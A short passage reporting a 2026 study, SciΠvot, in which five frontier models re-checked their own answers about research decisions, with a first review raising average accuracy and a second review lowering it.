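Checking can also introduce errors. In *SciΠvot* (2026), five frontier models reviewed their own answers to questions about research decisions, without being told which were wrong. In the first review, they corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. In the second, they corrected 264 and introduced 305, and average accuracy fell to 42.3%.
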